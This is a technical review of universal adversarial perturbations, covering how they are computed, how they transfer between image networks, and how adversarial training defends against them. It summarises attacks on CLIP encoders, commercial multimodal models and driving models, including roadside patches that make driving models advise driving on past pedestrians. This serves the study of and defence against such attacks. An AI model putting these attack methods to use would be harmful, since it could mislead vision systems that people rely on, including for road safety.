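$$\min_{\|v\|_p \leq \xi}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log p_t(x_i + v)$$

High-confidence search solves

$$\max_{x}\ z_t(x) - \lambda R(x)$$

If the base set contains only one image and there is no size limit, computing a universal perturbation becomes a high-confidence search, because the vector $v$ can replace the whole image and the attacker is in effect choosing the input. The two methods therefore differ mainly in how many inputs one change has to work on and how large the change may be.

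High-confidence search can also use averaging. Feature visualisation with random transformations averages the logit over shifted and rotated copies of one picture, while optimising a universal perturbation averages the loss over different photographs. In both cases, averaging cancels out patterns that raise the logit or loss for only one copy or photograph.

| | Universal perturbation | High-confidence search |
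|---|---|---|
| What varies | One vector, added to every input | Every pixel of one input |
| What stays fixed | The network and the base set | The network |
| Constraint | A limit on the vector's norm, often 10 out of 255 per pixel value | None, or a penalty on unnatural pictures |
| Data needed | Usually hundreds or thousands of images, though some methods need none | None |
| Usual confidence | Seldom reported, because success only requires a changed label | Often above 99%, but as low as a 22% median for pixel-by-pixel evolution on ImageNet |
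| What the result shows | A direction to which the network is sensitive on most inputs | A pattern that the network scores highly, possibly far from any photograph |

Nguyen and colleagues note that the network's median confidence in their patterned ImageNet images, 88%, was similar to its confidence in natural images, so high confidence does not distinguish search results from photographs. Their search did worst on dogs and cats, which make up many of the ImageNet classes. One explanation they offer is that a pattern typical of one breed also raises the scores of similar breeds, which lowers the probability of any single breed.

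A universal perturbation can also produce high confidence. After an image's label has changed, the optimisation can still reduce the cross-entropy loss above by increasing the network's confidence in the new label.

### An example with two coordinates

Suppose that each input has only two coordinates, $u$ and $z$. (In this example, $z$ is a coordinate and not a logit.) In class A, $u$ averages −2 with a standard deviation of 1, and $z$ averages 0 with a standard deviation of 0.1. Class B has an average $u$ of 2 and is otherwise the same. Both coordinates are independent and normally distributed. A linear classifier computes a score for class B,

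$$s = 4u + 20z$$

It chooses B when the score is positive, and its confidence in B is $1/(1 + e^{-s})$.

The weight on $z$ is a mistake, since $z$ has the same distribution in both classes. If the classes are equally common, the ideal score is $4u$, which would misclassify 2.3% of class A. The $z$ term raises this only to 3.7%, because $z$ hardly varies, so the mistake would be hard to notice in a test on ordinary data.

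Class A's scores average −8, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{16 + 4} \approx 4.5$. The gradient of the score is $(4, 20)$, with length 20.4. A universal vector of norm 0.5 in that direction therefore adds 10.2 to every score and raises class A's average to 2.2. The classifier now assigns about 69% of class A to class B. An input at the centre of class A moves from $(-2, 0)$ to about $(-1.9, 0.49)$, and the classifier assigns it to class B with 90% confidence.

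A vector of the same norm along $u$ adds only 2 to each score, and the classifier then assigns about 9% of class A to B, up from 4%. The gradient direction works much better because it uses the mistaken weight, which also moves the inputs about 5 standard deviations out in $z$. The inputs' log-density under class A's distribution falls by 12 on average, compared with about 0.1 for the vector along $u$.

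A high-confidence search without a penalty follows the same gradient, but it can always raise the score by going further. If it starts from $(0, 0)$, the classifier's confidence in B is 99.996% after a distance of 0.5. After a distance of 5, the score is 102 and $z$ is 49 standard deviations from its average, which lowers the log-density by about 1,200.

Now add a penalty for low density by maximising the score plus 4 times the log-density of class B. Setting both derivatives to zero gives

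$$4 - 4(u - 2) = 0, \qquad 20 - 4 \cdot \frac{z}{0.01} = 0$$

The search stops at $u = 3$ and $z = 0.05$. The score is 13, so the confidence is above 99.999%, yet the point is only 1 standard deviation from class B's average in $u$ and half a standard deviation in $z$. More than half of the real inputs in class B have a lower density than this point. If the weight on the log-density is 0.1 instead of 4, the search stops at $u = 42$ and $z = 2$, which are 40 and 20 standard deviations from the average.

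The classifier is almost certain in all of these searches, so whether the result resembles the data depends on the penalty. Tagade and Rumbelow report something similar for real networks. A search without constraints produces adversarial images with no representative features of the class, while their constrained search gave activations close to those of photographs.

The same is true of universal vectors. An attacker who wants to add 10.2 to every score while lowering the density as little as possible would choose about $(2.04, 0.10)$. This vector sends the same 69% of class A to class B, but the log-density falls by only 2.6. But it is four times as long as the short vector, and it moves the centre of class A to a point where both classes are almost equally likely. The classifier's uncertainty there would be justified, so this attack comes closer to changing the input's true class than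 to fooling the classifier. The short vector reaches a low-density region because the norm limit is the same in every direction, although the data vary ten times as much along $u$ as along $z$.

### Confident images as a substitute for photographs

Some researchers have used high-confidence search to supply the images from which they compute universal perturbations. In *Ask, Acquire, and Attack*, Mopuri, Uppala and Babu (2018) considered an attacker who has a trained network but none of its training data. Earlier attacks of this kind disturbed the network's activations without measuring whether labels changed. To optimise a fooling loss directly, the attacker needs inputs that the network already classifies, so the team used high-confidence search to generate images they called class impressions.

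The method has two stages:

1. **Search for images.** Start with random pixel values and raise the logit of a chosen class. At each step, slightly rotate, rescale, crop or recolour the image and add random noise of up to 10 units. Before each search, draw a confidence level at random between 55% and 99%, and stop when the network reaches it. Ten images for each ImageNet class make a base set of 10,000.
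2. **Train a generator.** Use these images to train a network that turns ten random numbers into a perturbation with no value above 10. The loss is much the same as NAG's, including the term that rewards variety.

The stopping point is random, so the base set does not consist of the highest-confidence images available. The team presumed that photographs get lower confidence when they are harder to recognise, and wanted a similar mixture of confidence levels in the base set.

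The perturbations also misled the networks on real photographs, although neither stage had used any. On the networks they were computed for, they changed between 60.7% (ResNet-152) and 92.4% (VGG-F) of labels. The average over six networks was 77.0%, compared with 56.6% for an earlier method that used no data and about 10% for random noise. A direction that misleads a network on its own synthetic images therefore often misleads it on photographs too.

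Mopuri and colleagues describe the result as close to that of the 2016 algorithm, which averaged 84.3% with real photographs. That comparison favours class impressions because the 2016 algorithm is a fairly weak optimiser. NAG is a better comparison because it trains a similar generator on photographs. On the four networks with results for both methods, NAG averaged 84.7% and class impressions averaged 70.1%. The gap was 6 percentage points on VGG-16 and more than 26 on ResNet-152.

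### Does the base set need to be confident?

Later results are evidence against Mopuri and colleagues' argument that a synthetic image is good enough for this purpose if the network classifies it with high confidence, as it does a real image.

In *Mining Data Impressions from Deep Models*, Nayak, Mopuri and colleagues (2021) searched for images that matched a target probability for every class, instead of maximising one class. The targets for one image might be 70% cat, 25% dog and 5% other animals. They drew these targets from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates lists of positive numbers that add up to 1, and used the network's weights to estimate which classes are similar. A class impression is the special case in which one class has a target of 100%.

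The mixed targets gave better perturbations, raising the fooling rate from 90.2% to 94.2% on CIFAR-10, from 91.3% to 96.4% on pictures of clothing and from 91.1% to 96.5% on handwritten digits. Nayak and colleagues attribute the gain to greater variety in the base set. The rates are surprisingly high because all three datasets have ten classes, and a perturbation that sent every image to one dominant class would change only about 90% of the labels. These perturbations must have had some other effect, which would be useful to identify.

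In their 2021 paper, Zhang and colleagues replaced the search for high-confidence images with jigsaw images, which are artificial patterns made without using the network. These patterns are smooth within small areas and mix coarse and fine detail, as photographs do. The table shows fooling rates for perturbations that the team computed from different base sets using the same loss. The average covers AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16, VGG-19 and ResNet-152.

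| Base set | Average | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform random noise | 61.4% | 47.2% |
| Flat images | 62.1% | 29.9% |
| Gaussian noise | 67.9% | 49.9% |
| Jigsaw images, one level of detail | 79.4% | 62.9% |
| Jigsaw images, mixed levels of detail | 84.1% | 65.4% |
| ImageNet photographs | 94.2% | 90.2% |

Class impressions averaged 73.9% on the same networks, about 10 points below the better jigsaw images. The images may not explain the whole gap, because the class-impression attack also used a generator and a different loss. Comparisons within the table are more reliable and suggest that the structure of the images matters a great deal. None of the artificial images in the table had to depict a class or make the network confident.

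Real photographs are still the best base set, and an attacker may not need many. Zhang and colleagues fooled VGG-16 on 96.0% of images using 64 photographs, which they randomly cropped, flipped and rotated during the optimisation. With the jigsaw images as the base set, the rate was 89.5%.

### Searching for a class against random backgrounds

The two methods are even closer in a 2020 paper by Zhang and colleagues. The team wanted to make targeted perturbations without the network's training photographs, so they used unrelated photographs instead, which worked almost as well. These photographs serve as varied backgrounds, and the optimisation searches for a faint pattern that the network classifies as the target class on any of them. The team could make out sea-lion-like shapes in the perturbations for "sea lion".

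The loss they used for this is

$$\max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} z_i(x + v) - z_t(x + v),\ -\kappa\Big)$$

where $z_i$ again stands for a logit. It falls as the target's logit rises relative to the strongest rival's. Once the target leads by $\kappa$ on some image, that image stops contributing, and the optimisation can concentrate on images where the target is still behind. A high-confidence search has no such ceiling, since it gains from every further increase in the logit.

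Zhang and colleagues tried two versions. The first follows the full gradient, which raises the target's logit and lowers the rival's. The second uses the rival's logit only to decide when to stop, so each step just raises the target's. They preferred the second version, reasoning that lowering the other logits might mix features of other classes into the perturbation. Researchers who make feature visualisations maximise the logit instead of the probability for a similar reason.

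But a pattern that looks more purely like its target is not always the better attack. With "sea lion" as the target, the full gradient achieved an average targeted success rate of 68.5% across five networks, compared with 66.7% for the version that only raises the target's logit. Most of the difference came from AlexNet, and the order was reversed on GoogLeNet and VGG-16. The preferred version did change more labels overall on all five networks. An attacker needs the target's logit to exceed those of the other classes, so lowering the other logits can help as much as raising the target's. Lowering them doesn't help someone who wants a picture of what the network has learned about sea lions.

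Zhang and colleagues list their attack alongside methods that use no data, but it uses thousands of ordinary photographs. Its average fooling rate is 86.1%, well above the 73.9% for class impressions. Anyone can collect such photographs, so keeping a training set secret offers little protection once the network itself is public.

### Universal attacks that a person can describe

A faint perturbation rarely tells a person much about the network. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, therefore gave up faintness and looked for visible features that mislead a network on many images. Their attacks fall outside the 2016 definition of a universal perturbation, because they limit the area that changes and not the size of the change. But the optimisation has the same form:

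$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x, T, l}\Big[-\log p_t\big(A(x, \delta, T, l)\big) + L_{\text{reg}}\Big]$$

Here $\delta$ is a change to the internal activations of BigGAN, a network that generates realistic pictures. In the main version of the attack, the generated picture becomes a patch covering one-sixteenth of the image. The function $A$ pastes the patch into a photograph $x$ at a random location $l$ after a random transformation $T$. The attacker doesn't control $x$, $l$ or $T$, so the patch has to work regardless of them. The term $L_{\text{reg}}$ penalises high-frequency patterns, much as in feature visualisation.

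Optional terms in $L_{\text{reg}}$ favor patches that look realistic and that a classifier would confidently assign to some class other than the target. This is useful for interpretation because a picture of a fly is expected to make a network output "fly", but finding that a picture of some other object does so might reveal a mistake the network has learned.

Restricting the search to pictures from a generator did not weaken the attack. Casper and colleagues compared seven versions on a ResNet-50, with 250 successfully disguised patches for each, and the version that optimised pixels directly was the least effective. This may be partly because they kept only patches that the network did not assign to the target class when they were shown alone, and universal perturbations tend to work because the network detects the target class in them. Pasting in a shrunken photograph of the target class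 had almost no effect; the network's average confidence in the target class was 0.24%.

The attacks still worked when printed, although the network's confidence was lower than a search on a computer usually achieves. The team printed the 10 best of 100 disguised patches and photographed each beside nine everyday objects. The network's average confidence in the target class was 31%, with a standard deviation of 32 points, so some combinations worked well and others hardly at all.

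The team tested whether a person could learn something true from the patches by using them to design attacks made only of natural photographs. Patches that made the network mistake bees for flies often contained brightly coloured circles. This suggested that the network might also classify a bee next to coloured balls as a fly, so the team pasted a photograph of a traffic light into a picture of a bee. The network's classification changed from bee, with 55% confidence, to fly, with 97% confidence.

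This is better evidence than a plausible reading of a picture, because the prediction could have failed, but it is still only a proof of concept. For most of these attacks, the researchers tried up to ten natural objects and displayed the 6 images out of 50 on which the chosen object worked best. The results show that such mistakes exist and that a person can find them, but not how often they affect typical images.

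Averaging over photographs gives this method an advantage over feature visualisation. Feature visualisation for "fly" produces whatever raises the fly score most, while a patch optimised on pictures of bees contains features that make the network mistake a bee for a fly. Patches targeting "fly" looked different when optimised on traffic lights than when optimised on bees. The difference between the methods matters most when two classes are alike. To make the network mistake Indian elephants for African ones, Casper and colleagues needed features that separate the two species, and they found no evidence that a method based on feature visualisation could suggest any. A picture of a typical African elephant would mostly contain features that both species share.

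### Is it low density against high confidence?

Density describes where an input lies relative to the data, while confidence describes how the classifier responds to it. Low density and high confidence often occur together, as they did for both the universal vector and the unpenalised search in the two-coordinate example. We therefore can't distinguish the two methods by saying that universal perturbations move inputs into regions of low density and high-confidence search finds the inputs of which the network is most certain.

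If anything, a search should end up further from the data when nothing limits how far it can go. Nayak and colleagues liken their synthetic images to adversarial examples with no limit on the perturbation, because the network classifies the synthetic images like training images even though the two look quite different.

Even a small perturbation can change the density substantially. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggested in 2016 that universal perturbations would be hard to detect because they are so small that they "do not significantly affect data distributions". But the vector in the example was short compared with the distance between the classes and still moved inputs 5 standard deviations out. PixelDefend's density model also assigned very low densities to images with random noise of up to 8 units, which is within the limit that most universal attacks use.

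The more important difference is what each method tests. Researchers measure a fooling rate on thousands of held-out photographs, so a successful universal perturbation shows something about how the network handles those photographs, whatever the perturbation does to their density. A high-confidence image shows only how the network responds to that image, so to learn from it how the network treats photographs, researchers have to make a prediction and test it, as Casper and colleagues did with the traffic light.

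## Does a perturbation made on one model work on others?

A perturbation made on one model often works on others, although usually on fewer inputs. In 2016 Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested each of their six $\ell_\infty$ perturbations on all six ImageNet networks. The table shows the fooling rates. Each row is the network they used to compute the perturbation, and each column is the network they tested it on.

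| Computed on | VGG-19 | VGG-16 | ResNet-152 | GoogLeNet | CaffeNet | VGG-F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 73.5% | 58.0% | 53.6% | 57.2% | 64.0% |
| VGG-16 | 73.1% | 78.3% | 63.4% | 56.5% | 55.8% | 63.4% |
| ResNet-152 | 45.5% | 47.0% | 84.0% | 50.5% | 46.3% | 46.3% |
| GoogLeNet | 39.8% | 39.2% | 45.5% | 78.9% | 43.8% | 46.2% |
| CaffeNet | 39.9% | 39.9% | 48.0% | 47.7% | 93.3% | 74.0% |
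| VGG-F | 42.1% | 42.1% | 47.4% | 48.4% | 71.8% | 93.7% |

The perturbation from VGG-19 fooled each of the other five networks on at least 53% of images, while the one from GoogLeNet fooled them on only 39% to 46%. The average fooling rate over all 30 pairs of different networks is 52.3%, compared with 84.3% for perturbations tested on their own network.

Perturbations transferred best between similar networks. VGG-16 and VGG-19 share a design and differ by three layers, and CaffeNet and VGG-F both have eight layers. In each pair, a perturbation made on either network fooled the other on 71% to 74% of images. In other pairs, transfer worked better in one direction than the other. The perturbation from VGG-16 fooled ResNet-152 on 63.4% of images, but the one from ResNet-152 fooled VGG-16 on only 47.0%, so transfer must depend on more than how similar two networks are.

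The table has no figures for random noise, which makes the lower rates hard to interpret. Random vectors fooled CaffeNet on 10% of images in the team's $\ell_2$ test, but Zhang and colleagues later found that random noise changed 42.7% of VGG-16's labels. The noise in the two tests may have differed in size. If random noise with a limit of 10 changed close to 42.7% of VGG-16's labels, the 39.2% rate for GoogLeNet's perturbation on VGG-16 would not be evidence of transfer, though the 73.5% rate for VGG-19's perturbation still would be.

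### Any new label, or the chosen one?

Park and colleagues reported in 2021 that targeted universal perturbations transfer less well to other networks than input-specific ones. They computed both kinds on a ResNet-18 with ten classes, under the same $\ell_2$ limit, then tested them on a VGG16 and on a second ResNet-18 trained from different random starting weights. On both networks and for every target class, the input-specific perturbations moved a larger share of images into the target class.

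Park and colleagues' result doesn't conflict with the 2016 table, because the two teams counted different things. The 2016 team counted an image if the second network gave it any new label, while Park and colleagues counted it only if the second network labeled it as the target class. They also left out images whose true class was the target and images on which the perturbation had failed to fool the first network.

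Suppose a universal perturbation for "bird" makes one network label 800 out of 1,000 pictures of other things as "bird". On a second network, it changes the labels of 500 of the 1,000 pictures, and 160 of the original 800 become "bird". The fooling rate on the second network is 50%, but the transfer rate as Park and colleagues count it is $160/800$, or 20%. The 2016 team also didn't test how well input-specific perturbations transfer, so the transfer rates it found for universal perturbations could be high and still be lower than those for input-specific ones.

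Park and colleagues took their result as a sign that networks share fewer of the non-robust features that universal perturbations use. Another possible explanation is that an input-specific attack can use its whole size limit to push one image far past the decision boundary. A universal perturbation may move many images only slightly past it, and those images are less likely to cross the boundary of another network. Comparing images from the two kinds of attack that the first network assigns to the target class with equal confidence would help separate these explanations.

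### What would transfer show?

For a perturbation to transfer across a nearly flat boundary, it needs a large enough component along the second network's boundary normals. That component can be small compared with the whole perturbation. In the 150,528 dimensions of an ImageNet photograph, the cosine of the angle between two unrelated directions is typically about 1/388. If a perturbation has a cosine of 0.1 with the second network's normals, it is still about 84 degrees away from them, yet it moves images towards the boundary 39 times as far as a typical random vector of the same length. Transfer is therefore good evidence that two networks share some sensitive directions, but the rest of their boundaries may be quite different. (If the second boundary is curved, the perturbation might instead cross it sideways, through a shared curved subspace.)

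Transfer doesn't explain why networks share these directions. All six networks in the 2016 table are convolutional and were trained on ImageNet. The shared directions could come from patterns in the photographs that any good classifier would learn to use, or from the way convolutional networks process an image. To separate these causes, researchers would need to compare networks that differ only in training data, and others that differ only in architecture.

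Park and colleagues ran an experiment that partly does the second of these. They returned to the relabelled images, in which only a universal perturbation indicates the class. This time they kept the hidden layers of an already trained network fixed and trained only a new last layer on these images. They then measured accuracy on ordinary images:

| Source of the hidden layers | Accuracy |
|---|---|
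| The ResNet-18 that the perturbations were computed on | 36.9% |
| A ResNet-18 with different starting weights | 35.0% |
| A VGG16 | 26.4% |
| A ResNet-18 trained to resist adversarial examples | 22.3% |

Changing the starting weights made little difference, while changing the architecture lowered the result by about ten points. This suggests architecture matters, although the comparison covers only one other architecture, whose hidden layers may have been less useful for this task. All the networks learned from the same photographs, so we can't tell from this experiment how much the data matter.

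### Perturbations made on many encoders at once

An attacker who can't see inside a model can compute one vector against $k$ other models instead:

$$\min_{\|v\|_\infty \leq \xi}\ \frac{1}{nk}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L_j(x_i + v)$$

Here $L_j$ is the loss on model $j$. Averaging over models cancels patterns that suit only one model, just as averaging over images cancels patterns that suit only one image. If the resulting perturbation misleads many models, this shows that some direction works on many models, but not that a perturbation made on any one of them would work on the rest.

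Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, used this approach against CLIP, a family of models that each combine an image encoder with a text encoder. Training gives a picture and its caption similar vectors, called embeddings. To classify a picture, CLIP compares its embedding $f(x)$ with the embedding $t_k$ of a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a dog". With all embeddings scaled to length 1 and a positive constant $\tau$, the logits are

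$$z_k(x) = \frac{f(x)\cdot t_k}{\tau}$$

When people use CLIP as a classifier, two classes tie where $f(x)\cdot(t_i - t_j) = 0$. These ties form ordinary decision boundaries, so the explanation based on shared normals and curvature can apply to CLIP directly.

The attack adds a perturbation that changes each value by at most 12 out of 255, chosen to make the embeddings of the clean and perturbed images as different as possible rather than to target any of these boundaries. This is close to Khrulkov and Oseledets's idea of disturbing a hidden layer. A targeted version moves the embedding towards that of a text the attacker chooses. Neither version needs labels, so the same perturbation can affect different systems that use such an encoder.

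The team used pools of 16, 32 and 64 encoders. The smallest contained eight convolutional networks and eight vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and use attention to relate them. Each step of the attack used only a quarter of the pool, favouring encoders that the perturbation had affected least or that the attack had rarely used. The researchers tested the perturbations on image classification and retrieval with CLIP encoders, and on captioning and question answering with larger models that generate text. They report that the attack succeeded more often with larger pools, and more often than six earlier methods. Part of the gain may come from the greater chance that a larger pool includes a model that closely resembles the one under attack.

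Transfer between tasks can also be weak. *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) computed universal perturbations to disrupt the matching of images with texts, using one CLIP encoder and another image-text model, ALBEF. All the methods it compared were notably less effective at disrupting captions from a third model, BLIP, or at making ALBEF fail to locate objects described in words. The paper attributes this to differences in data, architecture and training objective. Using many more encoders, as Huang and colleagues did, might have improved transfer.

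### Commercial models

Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization*, tested additive perturbations on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and other commercial models that answer questions about images. They had no access to the models' weights, so they computed the perturbations on several public image encoders, changing each pixel value by at most 16 out of 255. Each perturbation is meant to make the model describe a chosen target picture, such as one of a cat, whatever image the perturbation is added to.

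An attacker may have fewer than 20 images to compute each perturbation from, and the standard method compares random crops of the image and the target, so the gradients vary a lot from step to step. The team averaged over $m$ crops of the target, which divides the variance due to the choice of crop by $m$. They also started from a perturbation already trained on many other targets. Running 50 steps from that start worked about as well as 300 steps without it, and sometimes better.

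On images not used in the optimisation, the attack's success rate was higher than that of the best earlier universal method by 23.7 percentage points on GPT-4o and 19.9 points on Gemini 2.0. It must therefore have succeeded on at least 23.7% and 19.9% of those images, so one additive perturbation can carry over from public encoders to a commercial model. But both models are now old, and we can't infer from this result how their successors would respond. The allowance was also 16 rather than the usual 10, which makes the attack easier.

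### Patches on the roadside and in captions

*Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* tested transfer with visible patches instead of additive perturbations. In a driving simulator, the researchers put a patch on a bus shelter beside a crosswalk. Ten metres from the crosswalk, the patch took up 5% to 7% of the camera image's width. They optimised the patch without gradients, by querying one driving model about 6,000 times, and then tested it on two others. The table gives the share of video frames in which the model recommended driving on instead of braking for a pedestrian.

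| Patch optimised on | Dolphins | OmniDrive | LeapVAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 76.0% | 58.3% | 62.1% |
| OmniDrive | 61.7% | 84.4% | 68.5% |
| LeapVAD | 65.2% | 72.1% | 71.7% |

The paper doesn't report how often the models gave the same unsafe advice without a patch, so it's unclear how much the patch contributed to these high rates. It also doesn't test an ordinary poster in the same place, which might also affect their advice. Each rate comes from five simulated drives with 8 to 12 frames each, so differences of a few points mean little.

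The paper emphasises transfer rates, which it defines as the success on another model divided by the success on the original one. One of the reported rates is wrong by that definition. LeapVAD's patch should have a rate of $72.1/71.7$, or 101%, on OmniDrive, but the paper gives 85%, apparently from dividing by OmniDrive's 84.4% instead.

This error affects one of the paper's main conclusions, that transfer is strongest between Dolphins and LeapVAD because both use CLIP-based image encoders. Transfer between that pair succeeds 63.7% of the time, averaged over both directions, compared with 70.3% between LeapVAD and OmniDrive. Shared encoders may well help an attack transfer, but these results aren't evidence that they do.

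The researchers also optimised a single patch, which they call universal, on all three models. Its results ranged from 63.5% to 69.8%, lower than the LeapVAD patch's result on each model. Because the optimisation used all three models, this doesn't test whether the patch transfers to an unfamiliar one.

*CaptionFool* tests transfer between image collections, not between models. Its attack has full access to BLIP's weights and changes 7 of the 577 patches into which the model divides an image, about 1.2% of its area. The paper optimises these changes on 20 photographs from Flickr and tests them on 50 from another collection, COCO. BLIP produced the chosen caption 94% to 96% of the time. When the attack changed only three patches, the success rate varied by word, from 14% for "bulbs" to 80% for "bottle".

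Ranking this patch attack against the additive ones by success rate would be misleading, because it changes far fewer pixels but its total change can be nearly three times as large. Seven patches of 16 by 16 pixels contain 5,376 colour values, and if each changed by 255, the $\ell_2$ norm of the change would be about 18,700. An additive perturbation that changes each colour value by at most 10 over all 577 patches has an $\ell_2$ norm of at most about 6,660.

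### Following objects through a video

*Attack-Inference Aligned Universal Adversarial Attacks on Video Object Segmentation* (Shen, Liu and Ding, 2026) describes an attack on models that outline an object in each frame of a video. A user first picks out the object, for instance by clicking on it or drawing a box around it, and the model then follows it using a memory of earlier frames. The attack adds the same perturbation to every frame, changing each pixel value by at most 10 out of 255. Computing the perturbation requires the model's weights.

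On SAM3, a recent model of this kind, the attack reduced the average score on one set of 30 videos from 92.2 to 8.4 out of 100. The score measures how well the predicted area and outline match the correct ones. The best earlier attack, retrained under the same settings, reduced it to 55.4. On a harder collection, the new attack reduced the score from 60.3 to 24.6.

The perturbation transferred well between ways of selecting the object. Shen and colleagues optimised it with complete outlines, but it still reduced the score to 7.1 when the user clicked on a point and 7.6 when the user drew a box. It also worked when the user described the object in words. The selection method may matter so little because the attack targets the model's memory. The memory's contents were almost identical for outlines, points and boxes, with average cosine similarities of at least 0.98. Features in the part of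 the model that draws the final outline differed more, with similarities as low as 0.61.

The team also tested the method on other models, computing a new perturbation for each one. Scores fell from 89.0 to 12.1 on a version of SAM2 and from 87.9 to 18.3 on Cutie. These results show that the method works on several models, but not that a perturbation made on one model works on others.

### Are there still decision boundaries?

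A model that writes captions does have decision boundaries if it always picks the most probable next word. At each step it classifies the image together with the words so far, and its classes are the possible next words. The images that receive the caption $w_1, \dots, w_L$ form the region

$$R(w_1,\dots,w_L) = \big\{x : \arg\max_k z_k(x, w_1,\dots,w_{l-1}) = w_l \ \text{ for } l = 1,\dots,L\big\}$$

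Ignoring ties, every image belongs to exactly one such region, so boundaries and normals have their usual meaning. But crossing a boundary may only change the caption from "a dog on grass" to "a dog on the grass". A fooling rate that counted every changed caption would be of little use, so researchers look for a keyword or compare meanings.

A model that picks its words at random according to their probabilities can give the same image different captions, and a perturbation only makes some of those captions more likely. The classifier account is an analogy for such a model, but it could apply exactly if researchers grouped the answers into a few classes and looked at which class was most probable.

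Roadside patches also differ from the theory because they don't change every image by the same fixed vector. A patch replaces part of the scene, so the change in pixel values depends on what was there before, and the patch moves and grows in the camera image as the car approaches. The theorems about universal perturbations therefore don't cover this case, even if the output is only a choice between braking and driving on.

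To mark an object in a single image, a model classifies every pixel as object or background, and the boundary account applies to each pixel separately. In a video, the model also uses its memory of earlier frames. Shen and colleagues found that after earlier attacks had emptied the outline in the first frame, traces of the object remained in memory, and the model could use them to find it again. Perturbations trained only on first frames left the score at 26.2 and those trained only on later frames at 28.9, compared with 8.4 for training on both. Pushing the pixels of one frame across their boundaries is therefore not enough to make the model lose the object for the rest of the video.

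## Can training remove the vulnerability?

Training can make a network much harder to fool with a universal perturbation, but it usually lowers accuracy by a few percentage points. It works best when the perturbations used in training are updated as the network changes. Defences also help to test explanations of the vulnerability. For example, if curved decision boundaries cause the vulnerability, flattening them should reduce it.

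### Training on a fixed set of perturbations

In 2016 Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tried to make VGG-F more resistant to universal perturbations by training it on its own. They computed ten perturbations and trained the network for five more passes, adding one of the ten at random to about half of the images. They scaled the perturbation for each image to the smallest size that fooled the network, because this reduced overfitting.

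A new perturbation computed for the retrained network had a fooling rate of 76.2%, compared with 93.7% before retraining. After a second round of retraining with ten new perturbations, the rate was 80.0%, and further rounds never brought it below 76.2%. The error rate on clean images rose slightly. The test was fair because the attacker had full access to the retrained network.

The curved subspace found in 2017 suggests why the defence achieved so little. Suppose that almost any direction in a 100-dimensional subspace works as a universal perturbation, and that retraining completely flattens the boundary in ten of them. The attacker can still use the other 90. With $\kappa = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.2$, the bound from the theorem for curved boundaries rises from 31.5 in 100 dimensions to 32.6 in 90, so the perturbation needs to be only about 4% longer.

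In *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*, Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2018) suspect a different reason, which is that the network overfits to perturbations that stay the same throughout training. It could learn to ignore ten particular patterns but remain sensitive to similar ones.

In a retest on CIFAR-10, the 2016 defence and a method by Perolat and co-authors, which keeps adding perturbations to the pool, both gave a worse balance of accuracy and robustness than ordinary adversarial training, which computes new input-specific perturbations for every batch. They were also much slower, taking 3,118 and 3,840 seconds per pass compared with 189. The result is consistent with two explanations, that fresh perturbations prevent memorisation and that they cover more directions.

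### A perturbation that changes with the network

Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Adversarial Training*, replaced the pool with a single perturbation and updated it throughout training. They wrote the task as a min-max problem, where $w$ stands for the network's weights and $\ell$ for the training loss:

$$\min_{w}\ \max_{\|v\|_p \leq \xi}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(w, x_i + v)$$

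Ordinary adversarial training puts the maximum inside the sum, so each image gets its own worst perturbation:

$$\min_{w}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|v_i\|_p \leq \xi} \ell(w, x_i + v_i)$$

Input-specific perturbations are harder for a network to resist than universal ones. Suppose each of three images has one perturbation that fools the network on that image only. An attacker who can choose a different perturbation for each image succeeds on all three, but an attacker who must use the same perturbation on every image succeeds on only one.

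Solving the inner maximum exactly would mean computing a complete universal perturbation after every change to the weights. Shafahi and colleagues take one step instead and carry the result over to the next batch:

```
input: training images, size limit ξ
v ← 0
for each batch:
    update w to lower the average loss on x + v
    g ← average gradient of the loss on x + v with respect to v
    v ← v + ξ · sign(g)
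    clip every entry of v to the range from −ξ to ξ
```

Since $v$ starts at zero and each step has size $\xi$, every entry is always $-\xi$, 0 or $\xi$, and two steps are enough to reverse its sign. Mummadi and colleagues doubted that a perturbation updated in this way could keep up with the changing weights. Steps this large should help it keep up, and Shafahi and colleagues found that steps proportional to the gradient gave less robust networks.

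Universal adversarial training computes two gradients per batch, so it takes about twice as long as ordinary training. Adversarial training with seven steps per image computes eight, four times as many. A faster version of the universal method gets both gradients from the same backward pass, so it takes barely longer than ordinary training.

The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8 out of 255. The team computed new perturbations for each network, with full access to its weights.

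| Training | Clean images | Universal attack | Input-specific attack (PGD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 9.2% | 0.0% |
| Input-specific, one step (FGSM) | 91.4% | 51.0% | 0.0% |
| Input-specific, seven steps (PGD) | 87.3% | 86.1% | 45.8% |
| Universal | 93.5% | 91.8% | 17.2% |

The lower-compute version had the same clean accuracy, 93.5%, and 86.1% accuracy under the universal attack. For AlexNet on ImageNet, with a perturbation limit of 10, universal training caused a larger drop in clean accuracy, from 56.4% to 49.5%, and raised accuracy under attack from 3.9% to 42.0%. The lower-compute version reached only 28.3% under attack.

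The universally trained CIFAR-10 network still got most images wrong under the input-specific attack, so most images must still have had a decision boundary nearby. Training seems mainly to have removed what those boundaries had in common. Under both geometric theorems, this should protect against universal perturbations, but the result doesn't show whether the shared normals or the shared curvature changed.

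The result is also compatible with the low-density account, since training on perturbed images supplies data in the regions where the perturbation puts them.

### What still fools a hardened network?

Mummadi and colleagues' method lies between the two kinds of adversarial training. They split each batch into groups of $s$ images and compute one perturbation per group. With $s = 1$, this is ordinary adversarial training. As $s$ grows, each perturbation has to work on more images at once, and the training loss comes closer to the loss under a universal attack.

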